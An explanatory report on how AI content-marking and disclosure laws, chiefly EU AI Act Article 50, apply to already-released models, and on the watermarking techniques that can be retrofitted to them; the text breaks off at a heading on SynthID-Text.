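# Applying AI content marking and disclosure duties to models already released

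## What is marking, and why is it harder once a model has been released?

Marking means putting a machine-readable signal in or on text, an image, a sound recording or a video to show that AI made or altered it. People usually cannot see or hear the signal. Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, makes marking a legal duty. Companies whose products were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Making such an older product meet the duty is called retrofitting, and its difficulty depends more on who holds the model inside the product than on the product's age.

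According to Signal and Syntax (2026), a news digest, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would add SynthID, an invisible signal developed by Google DeepMind, to the images its products generate. Updates to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* (2026) record that the company extended the scheme to audio on 31 July and to text in the EU on 5 October. Because OpenAI runs these models on its own servers, it could start marking images without customers installing anything or changing how they requested them.

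Suppose someone downloaded an image model two years ago from Stability AI, which publishes most of its models for anyone to copy, and still runs it on a home computer. OpenAI's change does not affect that model, since the new measures cover only OpenAI's own products, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* pointed out. A change to Stability AI's own website would not affect it either. Like every other downloaded copy, it will go on producing the same pictures, marked or unmarked, until its owner decides otherwise.

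### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

A model is the trained network, which in practice is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, adjusted during training. A system is the usable product built around it. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) explains that Recital 97 of the AI Act treats a model as something that needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system. The EU's marking duty applies to systems, so somebody who only publishes a file of weights is in a different position from somebody who runs a website where visitors type a request and get a picture.

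The wrapper is the software between the model and the user. It passes requests to the model and returns the results, and it can mark those results without changing the model's weights.

A hosted model runs on servers that a company controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software send requests). Rijsbosch and colleagues note that a developer who offers a model only through an API keeps control of it even when clients build it into their own services. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. A model can be both, because "open-weight" describes who can obtain the parameters and "hosted" describes where a particular copy is running. Stability AI, for example, published weights and also ran a hosted service, DreamStudio. People unconnected to the developer can also host a downloaded model, and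 many do.

EU law divides the people involved into providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. An advertising agency that makes its pictures with an image generator is a deployer, but the designers who work under its instructions are not separate deployers. A person who makes a fake video at home for amusement is not a deployer, but someone who regularly earns money from such videos is. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that an organisation can hold both roles at once, for instance when it builds a generator in-house and then makes deepfakes with it.

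Providers mark AI content, and deployers label it. Labelling means giving people a notice they can see or hear, such as an icon in the corner of a video or a spoken sentence at the start of a recording. In the EU, it applies to a narrower range of content than marking does, mainly deepfakes (realistic images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic) and certain texts on matters of public interest. A hidden mark does not replace a label, and the European Commission is explicit that deployers cannot simply rely on the provider's mark. A label cannot replace a mark either. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images* makes the same distinction from the provider's side, since a visible notice may help a viewer but still give software nothing reliable to read.

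### Kinds of mark, and two ways of detecting

Signed metadata is a statement stored in a file alongside the content, much as a photograph's file holds the date and camera model. The provider records that AI made the content and adds a cryptographic signature that reveals later tampering. The form that comes up most often is Content Credentials, which follow an open standard from an industry coalition called C2PA. But a program can remove the metadata without changing how the picture looks. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that social media platforms often do this automatically, to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

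A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, for example in slight changes to pixels or in the choice of words, that a matching detector can recover. A provider can add one to finished content (a post-hoc watermark) or during generation. Text is usually marked with a decoding-time watermark, which biases the choice of each word piece as the model writes. A developer can also try to train the signal into the model's parameters, so that the model marks its output without any surrounding software. This weight-embedded watermark is the kind of most interest for open-weight models.

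Fingerprinting and logging do not change the content, so strictly speaking they are not marks. The provider keeps a compact description of each output (a fingerprint) or a word-for-word record (a log), and later checks a questioned file against these records.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is the EU's voluntary rulebook for showing compliance with the marking and labelling duties. For most images, audio, video and formatted documents, it requires both signed metadata and a watermark. OpenAI's help pages explain that metadata can hold more information, while a watermark is more likely to survive something like a screenshot. Text copied out of a chat window has no file to hold metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark for it, and exempts text too short to carry one. The Code also allows fingerprinting and logging,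 but does not accept either as sufficient.

Detection can mean reading a mark or judging content that has none, and people often confuse the two. OpenAI's public verification tool reads marks. It checks an uploaded image, audio file or PDF for Content Credentials and SynthID. OpenAI explains that it will find a signal only if the company's own tools processed the file and a supported signal remains. A blank result could therefore mean that the file is an ordinary photograph, a picture from another company's model, or a ChatGPT picture that has lost its marks. Most detectors also work with only one technique, so a program that reads one company's watermark generally cannot read another's.

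Forensic detection works without any mark. A program examines content for statistical traces that generated material tends to have and judges whether AI produced it, though the judgment may be wrong. A detector's accuracy is measured by its true positive rate, the share of AI content it correctly flags, and its false positive rate, the share of other content it wrongly flags. The method is attractive for older models because whoever made the content doesn't have to do anything. But Bontcheva and colleagues judged in June 2026 that forensic detection was not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements, and they left it optional.

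### What a late rule might try to reach

A marking rule introduced after a model's release could apply to systems the provider still controls, copies of the weights held by others, or content that already exists. The provider has far more power over some of these than others, though public discussion tends to group them together as "older AI".

A provider can change nearly everything about a system it still runs. It can sign or watermark the files that leave its servers, keep fingerprints of them, alter how a text model picks its words, or replace the model. The model's age matters little, because a post-hoc watermark works on a finished picture whichever model made it. Text is harder to mark because the usual method works while the model is writing, but a company that runs the model also controls that step. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer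 of the Claude models, set out in August 2026 how it would mark Claude's text. The obstacles for a provider that still runs its system are cost, quality and engineering time.

Programs installed on customers' own devices fall in between. The provider can ship an update, but a customer may never install it. Signing is also a problem, because a program that signs files on a user's laptop needs a secret key on that laptop, and a determined user may be able to extract it. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge this. They require signatories to keep signing keys confidential except where the setting does not permit it, and they give local deployment as their example.

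Once other people hold the weights, the original developer can influence what they do with the model but can't control it. The developer can publish a new version with a watermark trained in, bundle a marking step with the code, or release a free detector. It can also ask users in the documentation not to remove marks, which is all that Bontcheva and colleagues expect free and open-source releases to do about removal. People who download the model afterwards may benefit, but they can often switch the marking step off, and anyone with an old copy can ignore all of these measures.

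Some evidence suggests that such marks are easily lost. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, another developer of open image models, use an open-source watermarking library with some of their models. Rijsbosch and colleagues looked for that watermark in products built on the two companies' models and could not detect it in many of them. They do not establish why. The makers of those products may have left out the marking step, later processing may have destroyed the signal, or the particular model may never have had the step.

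The output of an old open-weight model can still be marked. A company that runs a 2024 copy behind its own website controls the wrapper around the model, so it can add metadata and a watermark just as OpenAI can. But once the model has been released, the original developer can no longer do this for everyone at once, and marking is up to whoever runs each copy. Some of them are businesses that a regulator could find, while others are private individuals who run the model on their own graphics cards and have no particular reason to cooperate.

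Content that already exists is the hardest to change. A provider could mark the copies in its users' accounts, but not the ones people have downloaded, cropped and reposted. If it kept its old outputs, it could compute fingerprints of them now and recognise them later. But privacy rules discourage keeping them, and Bontcheva and colleagues want providers to delete logged outputs once the logs have served their purpose. The remaining options are forensic detection or a label added by a publisher who knows where a picture came from. The European Commission does not require such labels on content generated before 2 August 2026, but it encourages deployers to add them where they can.

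Marks on old content are useless once their detector is no longer available. Under the Code, a provider who replaces a detector must make sure the new one still reads the earlier marks. A provider who shuts a detector down without replacing it, for example because the business is closing, must hand it to the authorities.

### The chain from developer to platform

Many people and organisations may handle a model or its output between training and the moment a member of the public sees the result. Rijsbosch and colleagues reduce this chain for image generators to four roles: the developer of the base model, downstream developers who adapt it, the provider of a system and the deployer. For retrofitting, it helps to include more steps, because someone can add or lose a mark at those steps too.

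Suppose a developer trains an image model and publishes the weights. A hobbyist fine-tunes it (trains it a little further on new pictures) to make it better at portraits, then uploads the result to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where others can download models. An inference host, a company that runs models on its servers for paying customers, offers the portrait version through an API. An app maker uses that API in a phone app it sells under its own brand. A magazine's marketing department makes a picture with the app and publishes it, and a reader posts it on a social network.

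The developer could have trained a watermark into the weights, and the hobbyist's further training might have weakened it. The hub could display a notice or decline to carry a model. The host and the app maker can each add marks to every picture they return. The magazine is in the best position to add a label that readers will see. The social network can preserve the metadata and show it to users, or strip it on upload. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that marking may happen at different stages and that an outside specialist firm may supply the technique, but a provider who relies on someone else's mark remains responsible for the result.

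Real companies do not always fill just one role in this chain. OpenAI trains image models, runs them and sells the finished product, so it occupies most of the chain and can choose the best place to put a mark. At the other extreme, Rijsbosch and colleagues describe websites and phone apps that offer image generation under their own trademark without disclosing whose model they use. At the time of their study, Hugging Face attached a small interface to many model pages, on by default for public models, where visitors could generate images directly. Hugging Face supplied the interface and the servers, while the model's owner controlled the model and its settings. Rijsbosch and colleagues found it quite unclear who should be responsible for the missing mark on such an image.

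At each link in the chain, we have to ask which marks the actor can still add or preserve, and whether the law requires that actor to do so. The party able to mark the output may not be the party required to. The developer of an open-weight model probably knows best how to mark its output but cannot change copies that have already been downloaded. A two-person app company can mark every picture it delivers but may not know that it has a duty to.

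## Which laws reach systems released before the rules applied?

The marking duty in Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act applies equally to old and new generative systems. It took effect on 2 August 2026 for newly released systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. California, China, South Korea and India also have marking or labelling laws, and none of them exempts a service because its model is old.

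### How the EU arrived at 2 December

Article 111 of the AI Act deals with products that predate its rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, added Article 111(4) for generative systems. It required providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 to "take the necessary steps" to comply with Article 50(2) by 2 December. The legislators said they wanted to give providers a reasonable time to adapt without disrupting the market.

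The European Commission had proposed a longer delay of six months. Its draft of 19 November 2025, which the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) compared with the original Act, would have given older systems until 2 February 2027. The Parliament wanted 2 November 2026. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on a deadline of 2 December 2026, which shortened the delay to four months.

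The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 50 began to apply six days later, on 2 August. Without the amendment, older systems would have had to comply on that date too, because the original Act gave them no extra time for marking.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm this reading. Paragraph 153 of the text published in July applies Article 50 to every system within its scope, whatever its release date, and treats the four months as a narrow exception. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but supervisors will presumably use them as a starting point.

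The exception covers only marking. If a company launched a chatbot in 2025 that can also draw pictures, it had until December 2026 to mark the pictures, but from 2 August 2026 it had to make sure that users knew they were talking to an AI. Deployers got no extra time, so a magazine that published a deepfake in September 2026 had to label it, even if the generator's provider did not yet have to mark its output.

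Article 111(4) is also unclear on some points. It mentions only systems "placed on the market", while the Act elsewhere also refers to systems "put into service", which includes tools that an organisation builds for its own use. The Commission gives both kinds the extra four months. The paragraph also doesn't distinguish between products still on sale and those their providers have stopped offering. Because providers often update their products, it may be unclear whether a version released in September 2026 was a new system or an old one. This has mattered much less since 2 December, because the provider must now mark the output either way, but it could still matter in a dispute over unmarked content from the four months before that date.

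### Why an old hiring tool can stay as it is

The Act treats older high-risk systems differently. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the main high-risk requirements start to apply has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Those requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed sensitive purposes, such as choosing between job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that serve as safety parts of regulated products.

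The European Parliament and Council made the protection for existing systems fairly generous by tying it to when the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market. A company that lawfully sold one copy of its hiring software before the rules applied can keep selling copies without new certification as long as the design stays the same. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

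A provider of an old hiring tool can therefore avoid the new requirements by leaving the tool unchanged, but a provider of an old image generator who did the same would now be in breach. The rules may differ because the high-risk ones govern how a company designs, documents and tests a system. That work is hard to redo afterwards, whereas a company can often add a mark to finished output.

Some systems fall under both the high-risk rules and the marking rules. If an old hiring tool also writes long letters to applicants, its provider can't use the high-risk exemption to avoid marking the letters. The European Commission explains in a footnote to paragraph 153 that the duties are cumulative and that the exemption covers only the high-risk requirements.

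### Content made before the deadline

The provider of an older system has to start marking its output, but under paragraph 154 of the guidelines, images, audio, video and text generated before 2 August 2026 do not need marks. The same cut-off applies to visible labels on deepfakes.

Whether text on matters of public interest needs a label depends on when it is published. A news site that generates an article in July 2026 and publishes it in September must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A deepfake video generated in July needs no label, even if it is first published in September. The European Commission does not expect publishers who label old deepfakes voluntarily to audit their archives or change packaging they have already printed.

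The guidelines do not specifically address what an older system generated between 2 August and 2 December. These files can most likely stay unmarked too, since the provider did not yet have to mark output in those months and it would be odd if a duty to go back and mark it arose later. A viewer can therefore infer very little from a missing mark on any picture made before December 2026, even if its provider now complies fully.

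### Which older products have nothing to mark

Many products that use AI fall outside Article 50(2), however old they are. The Act exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the user's material. The European Commission treats spellchecking, translation, noise reduction and red-eye removal as exempt, but not summarising a text, replacing a face or removing a person from a photograph in a way that changes its meaning.

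The Commission also leaves out single words, image captions and source code, including comments that are integral to the code. A company with an old coding assistant may therefore have nothing to retrofit for the code itself, though the explanations the assistant writes in chat are presumably ordinary text. Systems authorised by law to detect or prosecute crime are separately exempt.

A free and open-source licence does not take a system outside Article 50, although publishing weights alone does not trigger the duty.

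### How good the marks have to be

Article 50(2) requires the provider's marking and detection methods to have four qualities. The European Commission defines them in paragraph 79 of the guidelines:

- **Effective:** the provider's detector can find its marks, and people can use it to tell the system's output from other content.
- **Reliable:** the method separates AI content from other content accurately under normal conditions.
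- **Robust:** it still does so after common alterations, and after deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** it works across different providers' systems, whichever marking techniques they use.

None of these definitions includes a minimum detection rate or a maximum error rate, so a provider can't tell from a test alone whether it meets them.

The Act requires the four qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Commission considers a method feasible if someone could implement it with currently available technology, within the system's architecture and operating environment. This test is objective, so a small company can't call watermarking infeasible just because none of its engineers knows how to do it.

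The mention of architecture could help some providers of older systems. A provider would have a serious argument if its system's design left no point at which any available method would work. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers would struggle to make that argument, because it can process every finished file before the customer receives it.

The words about feasibility appear in the second sentence of Article 50(2), which covers the four qualities, but not in the first, which sets out the duty to mark. Read literally, the article means that a provider who can't make a mark robust must still add the best mark available. The Commission accepts, however, that nobody has to use a method that does not exist or can't work in their system. The literal reading and the Commission's would probably give different answers only for a system whose output could carry no mark at all,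 and such systems must be rare.

A cost out of proportion to a small gain in transparency can help justify weaker marking or none, but the Commission's examples are narrow. A car's navigation system may use metadata alone if the maker has taken effective measures to keep its output in the car. Strictly technical output, such as an engineering design, may need no mark if only a limited group of professionals inside the companies involved will see it and safeguards keep it there. Content that a video game generates and immediately discards may also go unmarked if marking is infeasible and players know it is AI-generated.

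Providers also have to keep up as the technology improves. A watermark that was good enough in 2026 may fall behind the state of the art a few years later, so providers may have to retrofit a model again after the December deadline.

### The Code's two layers, and what a signature proves

The Act does not prescribe a technique, and in principle one with all four qualities would be enough. Bontcheva and colleagues concluded that no technique currently has all four for most content that can spread online. Their Code of Practice therefore requires two layers, signed metadata and a watermark, for everything except free-form text and a few closed products. The signed metadata must also include a time stamp where the system can supply one.

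Free-form text needs only the watermark, and only in passages of more than 200 tokens (word pieces), or very roughly 150 English words. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that watermarks are less reliable at this length than in very long passages.

A signatory may use a different technique, even a single one, if it can prove to the authorities that the result is at least as good. Until there are recognised benchmarks, it can rely on its own documented tests, which the authorities may review. This option could help the provider of an older system that can't easily support both layers.

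Signing the Code makes compliance easier to demonstrate, but Bontcheva and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Parliament and Council likewise note that such codes do not give a presumption of conformity, under which authorities would treat a product as compliant unless someone showed otherwise. A signatory can therefore still be in breach if its marks are inadequate.

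The benefits of signing the Code are mostly practical. The European Commission promises that supervisors will focus on whether signatories have carried out the Code's measures, and it allows authorities to take those measures into account when setting fines. A signatory that opts out of part of the Code loses the benefits for that part.

Companies that don't sign the Code have to show by other means that they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. They can expect more requests for information. The European Commission also points out that national authorities will assess these companies' methods individually, so several authorities could assess the same method.

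By 18 November 2026 the European Commission listed 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. The section on marking had 103 signatories and the section on labelling had 219, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that had signed the marking section. Stability AI, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list. Their absence does not mean that they are breaking the law, but they will have to show for themselves that they comply.

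The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI content carries marks. Many of the 103 are small firms, and some sell marking tools or use AI in recruitment or translation. A few of the larger signatories probably produce most of the output. The list also doesn't show whether a signatory has finished retrofitting its older products.

### Fines, supervisors and the first days

Authorities can fine a company that breaches Article 50 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the European Parliament and Council extended this rule to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown that category. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

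Several authorities share enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, including those of small app makers that use somebody else's model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain.

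Enforcement against the smaller providers may well start slowly. One reason the legislators gave for postponing the high-risk rules was that member states were late in setting up their national authorities, and the marking rules depend on many of the same authorities.

News coverage on 2 December presented the date mainly as the start of new rules. The Polish outlet iMagazine reported in *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) that technical marking of text, images, audio and video was now compulsory. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reported that a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent began the same day, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

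In Hungary, Gábor (2026) asked in *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek* whether students and businesses that use AI should be afraid. The marking duty that began that day applies to providers, and the Commission treats a student who writes homework with AI as a personal user with no labelling duty. By 5 December there had been no reports of a fine or formal investigation over a missing mark.

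### California, China, South Korea and India

Lawmakers outside the EU have mostly tied the duty to offering a service, so a system's release date does not come into it.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to anyone who creates a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. A second law, AB 853, delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply in the EU. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of a violation counts as a separate violation.

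SB 942 applies to generative systems based on their number of monthly users, regardless of release date. It covers a 2023 image generator with two million monthly users, but not a new one with 900,000 until it grows. AB 853 exempts older cameras and other recording devices, since its rules cover only those that a manufacturer first produces for sale in the state from 2028 onwards. The legislature wrote no similar exemption for older generative systems. AB 853 also places duties on large platforms and on sites that host generative systems, starting in January 2027.

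China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued them in March 2025, which gave companies less than six months to prepare. The measures cover online services that generate text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes for the public. A provider must put a hidden label in each file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. In many cases, it must also add a label that users can see. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

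The Chinese measures have no grace period for services that were already running. Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for this kind of generation, had required many of those services to put technical marks on their output since January 2023.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A company that offers a product or service based on generative AI must tell users so in advance and must indicate that AI generated the output. The Act sets no separate date for services that were already available. Fines can reach 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the government announced that it would not impose them for at least a year, and this delay is the same for new and existing services.

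India allowed the least time to comply. The government announced amendments to its IT rules on 10 February 2026 and brought them into force ten days later, with no exception for tools that were already in use. The amendments apply to online intermediaries whose tools let people create or alter realistic audio, images or video, but they don't cover plain text. Intermediaries must label the resulting content prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or a similar signal with a unique identifier. Those that fail to do so risk losing their legal protection against liability for what their users post.

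A company might have offered the same image generator in all five places since 2023, with more than a million monthly users. It would have had to start marking or labelling in China in September 2025, in South Korea in January 2026, in India in February and in California in August. The EU's deadline for older systems came last. If the company had already added metadata for China, it would have had part of the EU's two layers in place, but it might still have needed a cryptographic signature and a watermark.

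| Law | What triggers the duty | Applies from | Treatment of older systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providing a system that generates audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Extra time until 2 December 2026, then the same duty; content from before 2 August 2026 needs no mark |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (for contrast) | Providing or using a system in a high-risk category | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Generally exempt until the design changes significantly; systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |
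| California, SB 942 as amended by AB 853 | Creating a publicly accessible generative system with more than a million monthly visitors or users | 2 August 2026 | Same date and duty as new systems |
| China, labelling measures | Offering the public an online service that generates content | 1 September 2025 | Same date and duty as new services; many already had to mark under rules from 2023 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Offering a product or service based on generative AI | 22 January 2026 | Same date and duty as new services; no fines for at least the first year |
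| India, 2026 amendments to the IT rules | Offering a tool that creates or alters realistic audio, images or video | 20 February 2026 | Same date and duty as new tools |

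## Can marks be added around an existing model without retraining it?

Marks can be added to an existing model's output without retraining, provided that whoever runs the model wants to add them. A company can watermark the finished pictures from an old image model, or change how an old text model picks its words, without changing the weights. Text is harder to mark than pictures, sound or video, particularly for a company that rents its model from somebody else. Anyone who runs the weights directly can leave out the marking step.

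### One request, three places to act

Suppose a bicycle shop asks an AI assistant released in 2024 for a leaflet with a picture and 300 words of text. The assistant's company runs a text model and an image model on its own servers, and its wrapper sends each model part of the job.

The wrapper can add a mark while the model is generating its output. A text model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software outside the weights then draws one. The company can change how that software draws tokens to add the mark. Many image models start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, and Rijsbosch and colleagues describe a technique that hides a pattern in the starting noise. Marking at this stage requires no retraining, but it does require access to the generation process.

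Once the picture is finished, the wrapper can pass it to a separate watermarking program. Similar programs exist for sound and video. When the wrapper saves the leaflet as a PDF, it can also attach signed metadata. It should do this last, because the signature covers the exact contents of the file and adding a watermark later would invalidate the signature.

### Marking finished pictures

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Image is a post-hoc watermark. According to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google chose this design largely because one system had to cover all its image models, including future ones. A watermark tied to the inner workings of one model would need a new detector for each model or version. Google had used SynthID-Image on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025.

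The system consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, that are trained together. The encoder takes a picture and returns a nearly identical copy with a mark in it. The training software then edits the copy at random, for instance by cropping, compressing or rotating it, and passes it to the decoder. The decoder also receives edited pictures without a mark and has to tell the two kinds apart. After each mistake, the software slightly adjusts both networks, while a limit on the visible difference stops the encoder from adding an obvious stamp. Over many rounds, the encoder learns to make changes that survive editing and the decoder learns to find them.

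After training, the developers choose the threshold score at which the decoder reports a mark. A lower threshold catches more marked pictures but also flags more unmarked ones. Developers usually set an acceptable false positive rate, then measure how many marked pictures the decoder catches at that rate.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partner companies, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit. They set the threshold so that the decoder wrongly flagged an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures under the harshest edits. SynthID-O detected 99.98% of marked pictures when edit strength varied at random and 99.72% when every edit was at its harshest. Meta's open tool Watermark Anything, the best of the others, detected 90.62% and 83.37%. The gap was widest for harsh combinations of edits, where SynthID-O detected 98.06% and Watermark Anything 55.96%.

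These are very good figures, but Google was testing its own product on edits its researchers had selected. The figures measure how well the mark survives ordinary editing and don't cover deliberate attempts to remove it.

Gowal and colleagues measured quality by showing people one picture at a time and asking them to look for visible flaws. For each tool, they collected 5,000 ratings of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones. SynthID-O increased the rate of reported flaws the least, and StegaStamp, an older tool whose marks survived many edits well, increased it the most. Two other tools did well on the usual automatic measures of image quality but poorly with human raters, so a provider that relies only on automatic measures could easily miss damage that its customers will see.

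Some pictures are hard to mark invisibly, including logos with a few flat colours, sparse drawings and black-and-white photographs. A provider can use a weaker mark on such pictures or leave them unmarked, but it will then detect fewer of them as AI-generated. An old logo generator may therefore be harder to retrofit than one that produces detailed, colourful scenes.

Companies that can't get SynthID can use open tools. Meta's researchers published one of the strongest, *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025. *Pixel Seal* uses an embedder to hide a message in a picture and an extractor to read it back. Training again includes simulated edits, but a third network now keeps the mark invisible. This network learns to distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones, while the embedder learns to make marks it can't detect. The researchers first train the embedder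 to make strong, visible marks, then fade them only once the extractor can read the message reliably.

Pixel Seal calculates the mark on a copy of the picture reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, then enlarges the mark to fit the original. It weakens the mark in areas such as a clear sky, where people would notice it, and allows more change along edges. For AI-generated pictures, the marked version doesn't have to match the original exactly, because the customer never sees the unmarked one.

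Adding Pixel Seal to an existing product requires little more than an extra processing step. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) reports that researchers marked 500 finished images this way, without modifying the model that generated them. Each mark was a message of 256 bits (ones and zeros), and the researchers counted it as present if the extractor read at least 75% of the bits correctly.

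An unmarked picture should match about half the bits by luck. If each bit behaved like an independent coin toss, fewer than one unmarked picture in a quadrillion would match at least 75% of the bits. But Gowal and colleagues point out that the bits usually don't act like fair coin tosses, and recommend measuring false positives on large numbers of real, unmarked pictures.

In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested openly available marking tools and also ran the detectors on unmarked pictures. Across all versions of TrustMark, an open tool from Adobe, the error-correcting detector reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of these pictures. A provider that trusted this detector would wrongly flag roughly one ordinary photograph in ten. The researchers recommend that the detector check for the provider's own message rather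 than accept any message that looks valid.

In tests covering 32 routine edits, Pixel Seal offered the best balance of quality, robustness, false positives and cost for both images and video. The tests included only tools that anyone can obtain, which excluded SynthID. Google's researchers published their own comparison before Pixel Seal appeared, so it is unclear whether SynthID or Pixel Seal is better. For a small company, the licence may matter more. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that some published watermarking models had no licence, which makes them risky to build into a commercial product.

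They also found that the same detector could read different bits on two common types of processor, because the software converted colours slightly differently on each. A provider that marks pictures on its servers and checks them on phones should test the detector on both.

### Sound and video

Audio watermarks work in much the same way. AudioSeal, another open tool from Meta, adds a faint signal to a recording. It was the best audio option in tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues. Its developers trained it to keep the signal where louder sounds mask it and to detect it at each moment of the recording, so it can find a few seconds of generated speech inside a longer clip. They designed it with voice cloning in mind and evaluated it mainly on speech, so a company with an old music generator has less evidence that it would work and would need to do its own tests.

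Marking each frame of a video separately would be slow, but Pixel Seal can reuse its image network without further training by pooling the watermark over time. The main difficulty is compression, which stores mostly the differences between frames and can weaken a faint watermark. Meta's earlier tool, Video Seal, addresses this by simulating video compression, among other edits, during training.

Post-hoc marking takes some extra computing time, which Gowal and colleagues aim to keep below 10% of the time it takes to generate the content. The program can mark a long recording or video while the model is still generating the rest, but it can't mark a single image until the model has finished it. The extra time is probably minor for most companies that already run a large image model.

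### Marking text while the model writes

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known decoding-time watermark, which goes through these steps for each new token:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
2. The software uses a secret key and the preceding text to set up a random number generator. Anyone with the key can repeat this step exactly.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list of favoured tokens and a "red" list of the rest. The green list contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ.
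4. The software adds a fixed boost, δ, to the score of every green token.
5. It turns the adjusted scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

Suppose the model is describing a bicycle frame and assigns "sturdy" and "strong" a 50% probability each. If only "sturdy" is green, a boost of 2 raises its probability to about 88%. But if one word already has a 99.9% probability, the same boost raises a green alternative from 0.1% to only about 0.7%. The watermark therefore has most of its effect where several words would do, and it rarely forces a bad one.

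The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It recreates the green list at each position and counts how many of the tokens are green. In text that somebody wrote without the key, the green share should be close to γ. The detector measures the excess with a z-score:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens and g is the number of green ones. The top of the fraction is how many more green tokens there are than expected by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

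With γ = 0.25, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector finds 80 in a passage of that length, the excess is 30 and z is about 4.9. This is above the threshold of 4 used in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, so the passage would count as watermarked. In theory, that threshold wrongly flags about three unmarked passages in 100,000.

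In a passage of 1,000 tokens with the same share of green tokens, 40%, the detector finds 400 green tokens, while 250 would be expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 13.7, so z is about 11. The text is five times as long, but z has only slightly more than doubled because z grows with the square root of the length.

This arithmetic helps explain the 200-token floor in the Code of Practice. At a green share of 40%, z passes 4 after about 134 tokens, so a 200-token passage leaves some margin. However, the 40% is an assumption. If the model had fewer real choices and the green share were 30%, z would be about 1.6 at 200 tokens, and the detector would need about 1,200 tokens to reach 4.

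| Tokens | Green share | z | Above the threshold of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | 4.9 | Yes |
| 200 | 30% | 1.6 | No |
| 1,000 | 40% | 11.0 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 30% | 3.7 | No |

A provider can set the theoretical false positive rate by choosing the detector's threshold, but it can't fully control how many marked passages the detector misses. *BiMark* (2025) notes that the miss rate depends on how uncertain the model was about its next word. According to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), detectors that use z-scores also produce somewhat more false positives in practice than the formula predicts. A provider should therefore test its threshold on real human writing before using the detector to accuse anyone.

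### How SynthID-Text differs

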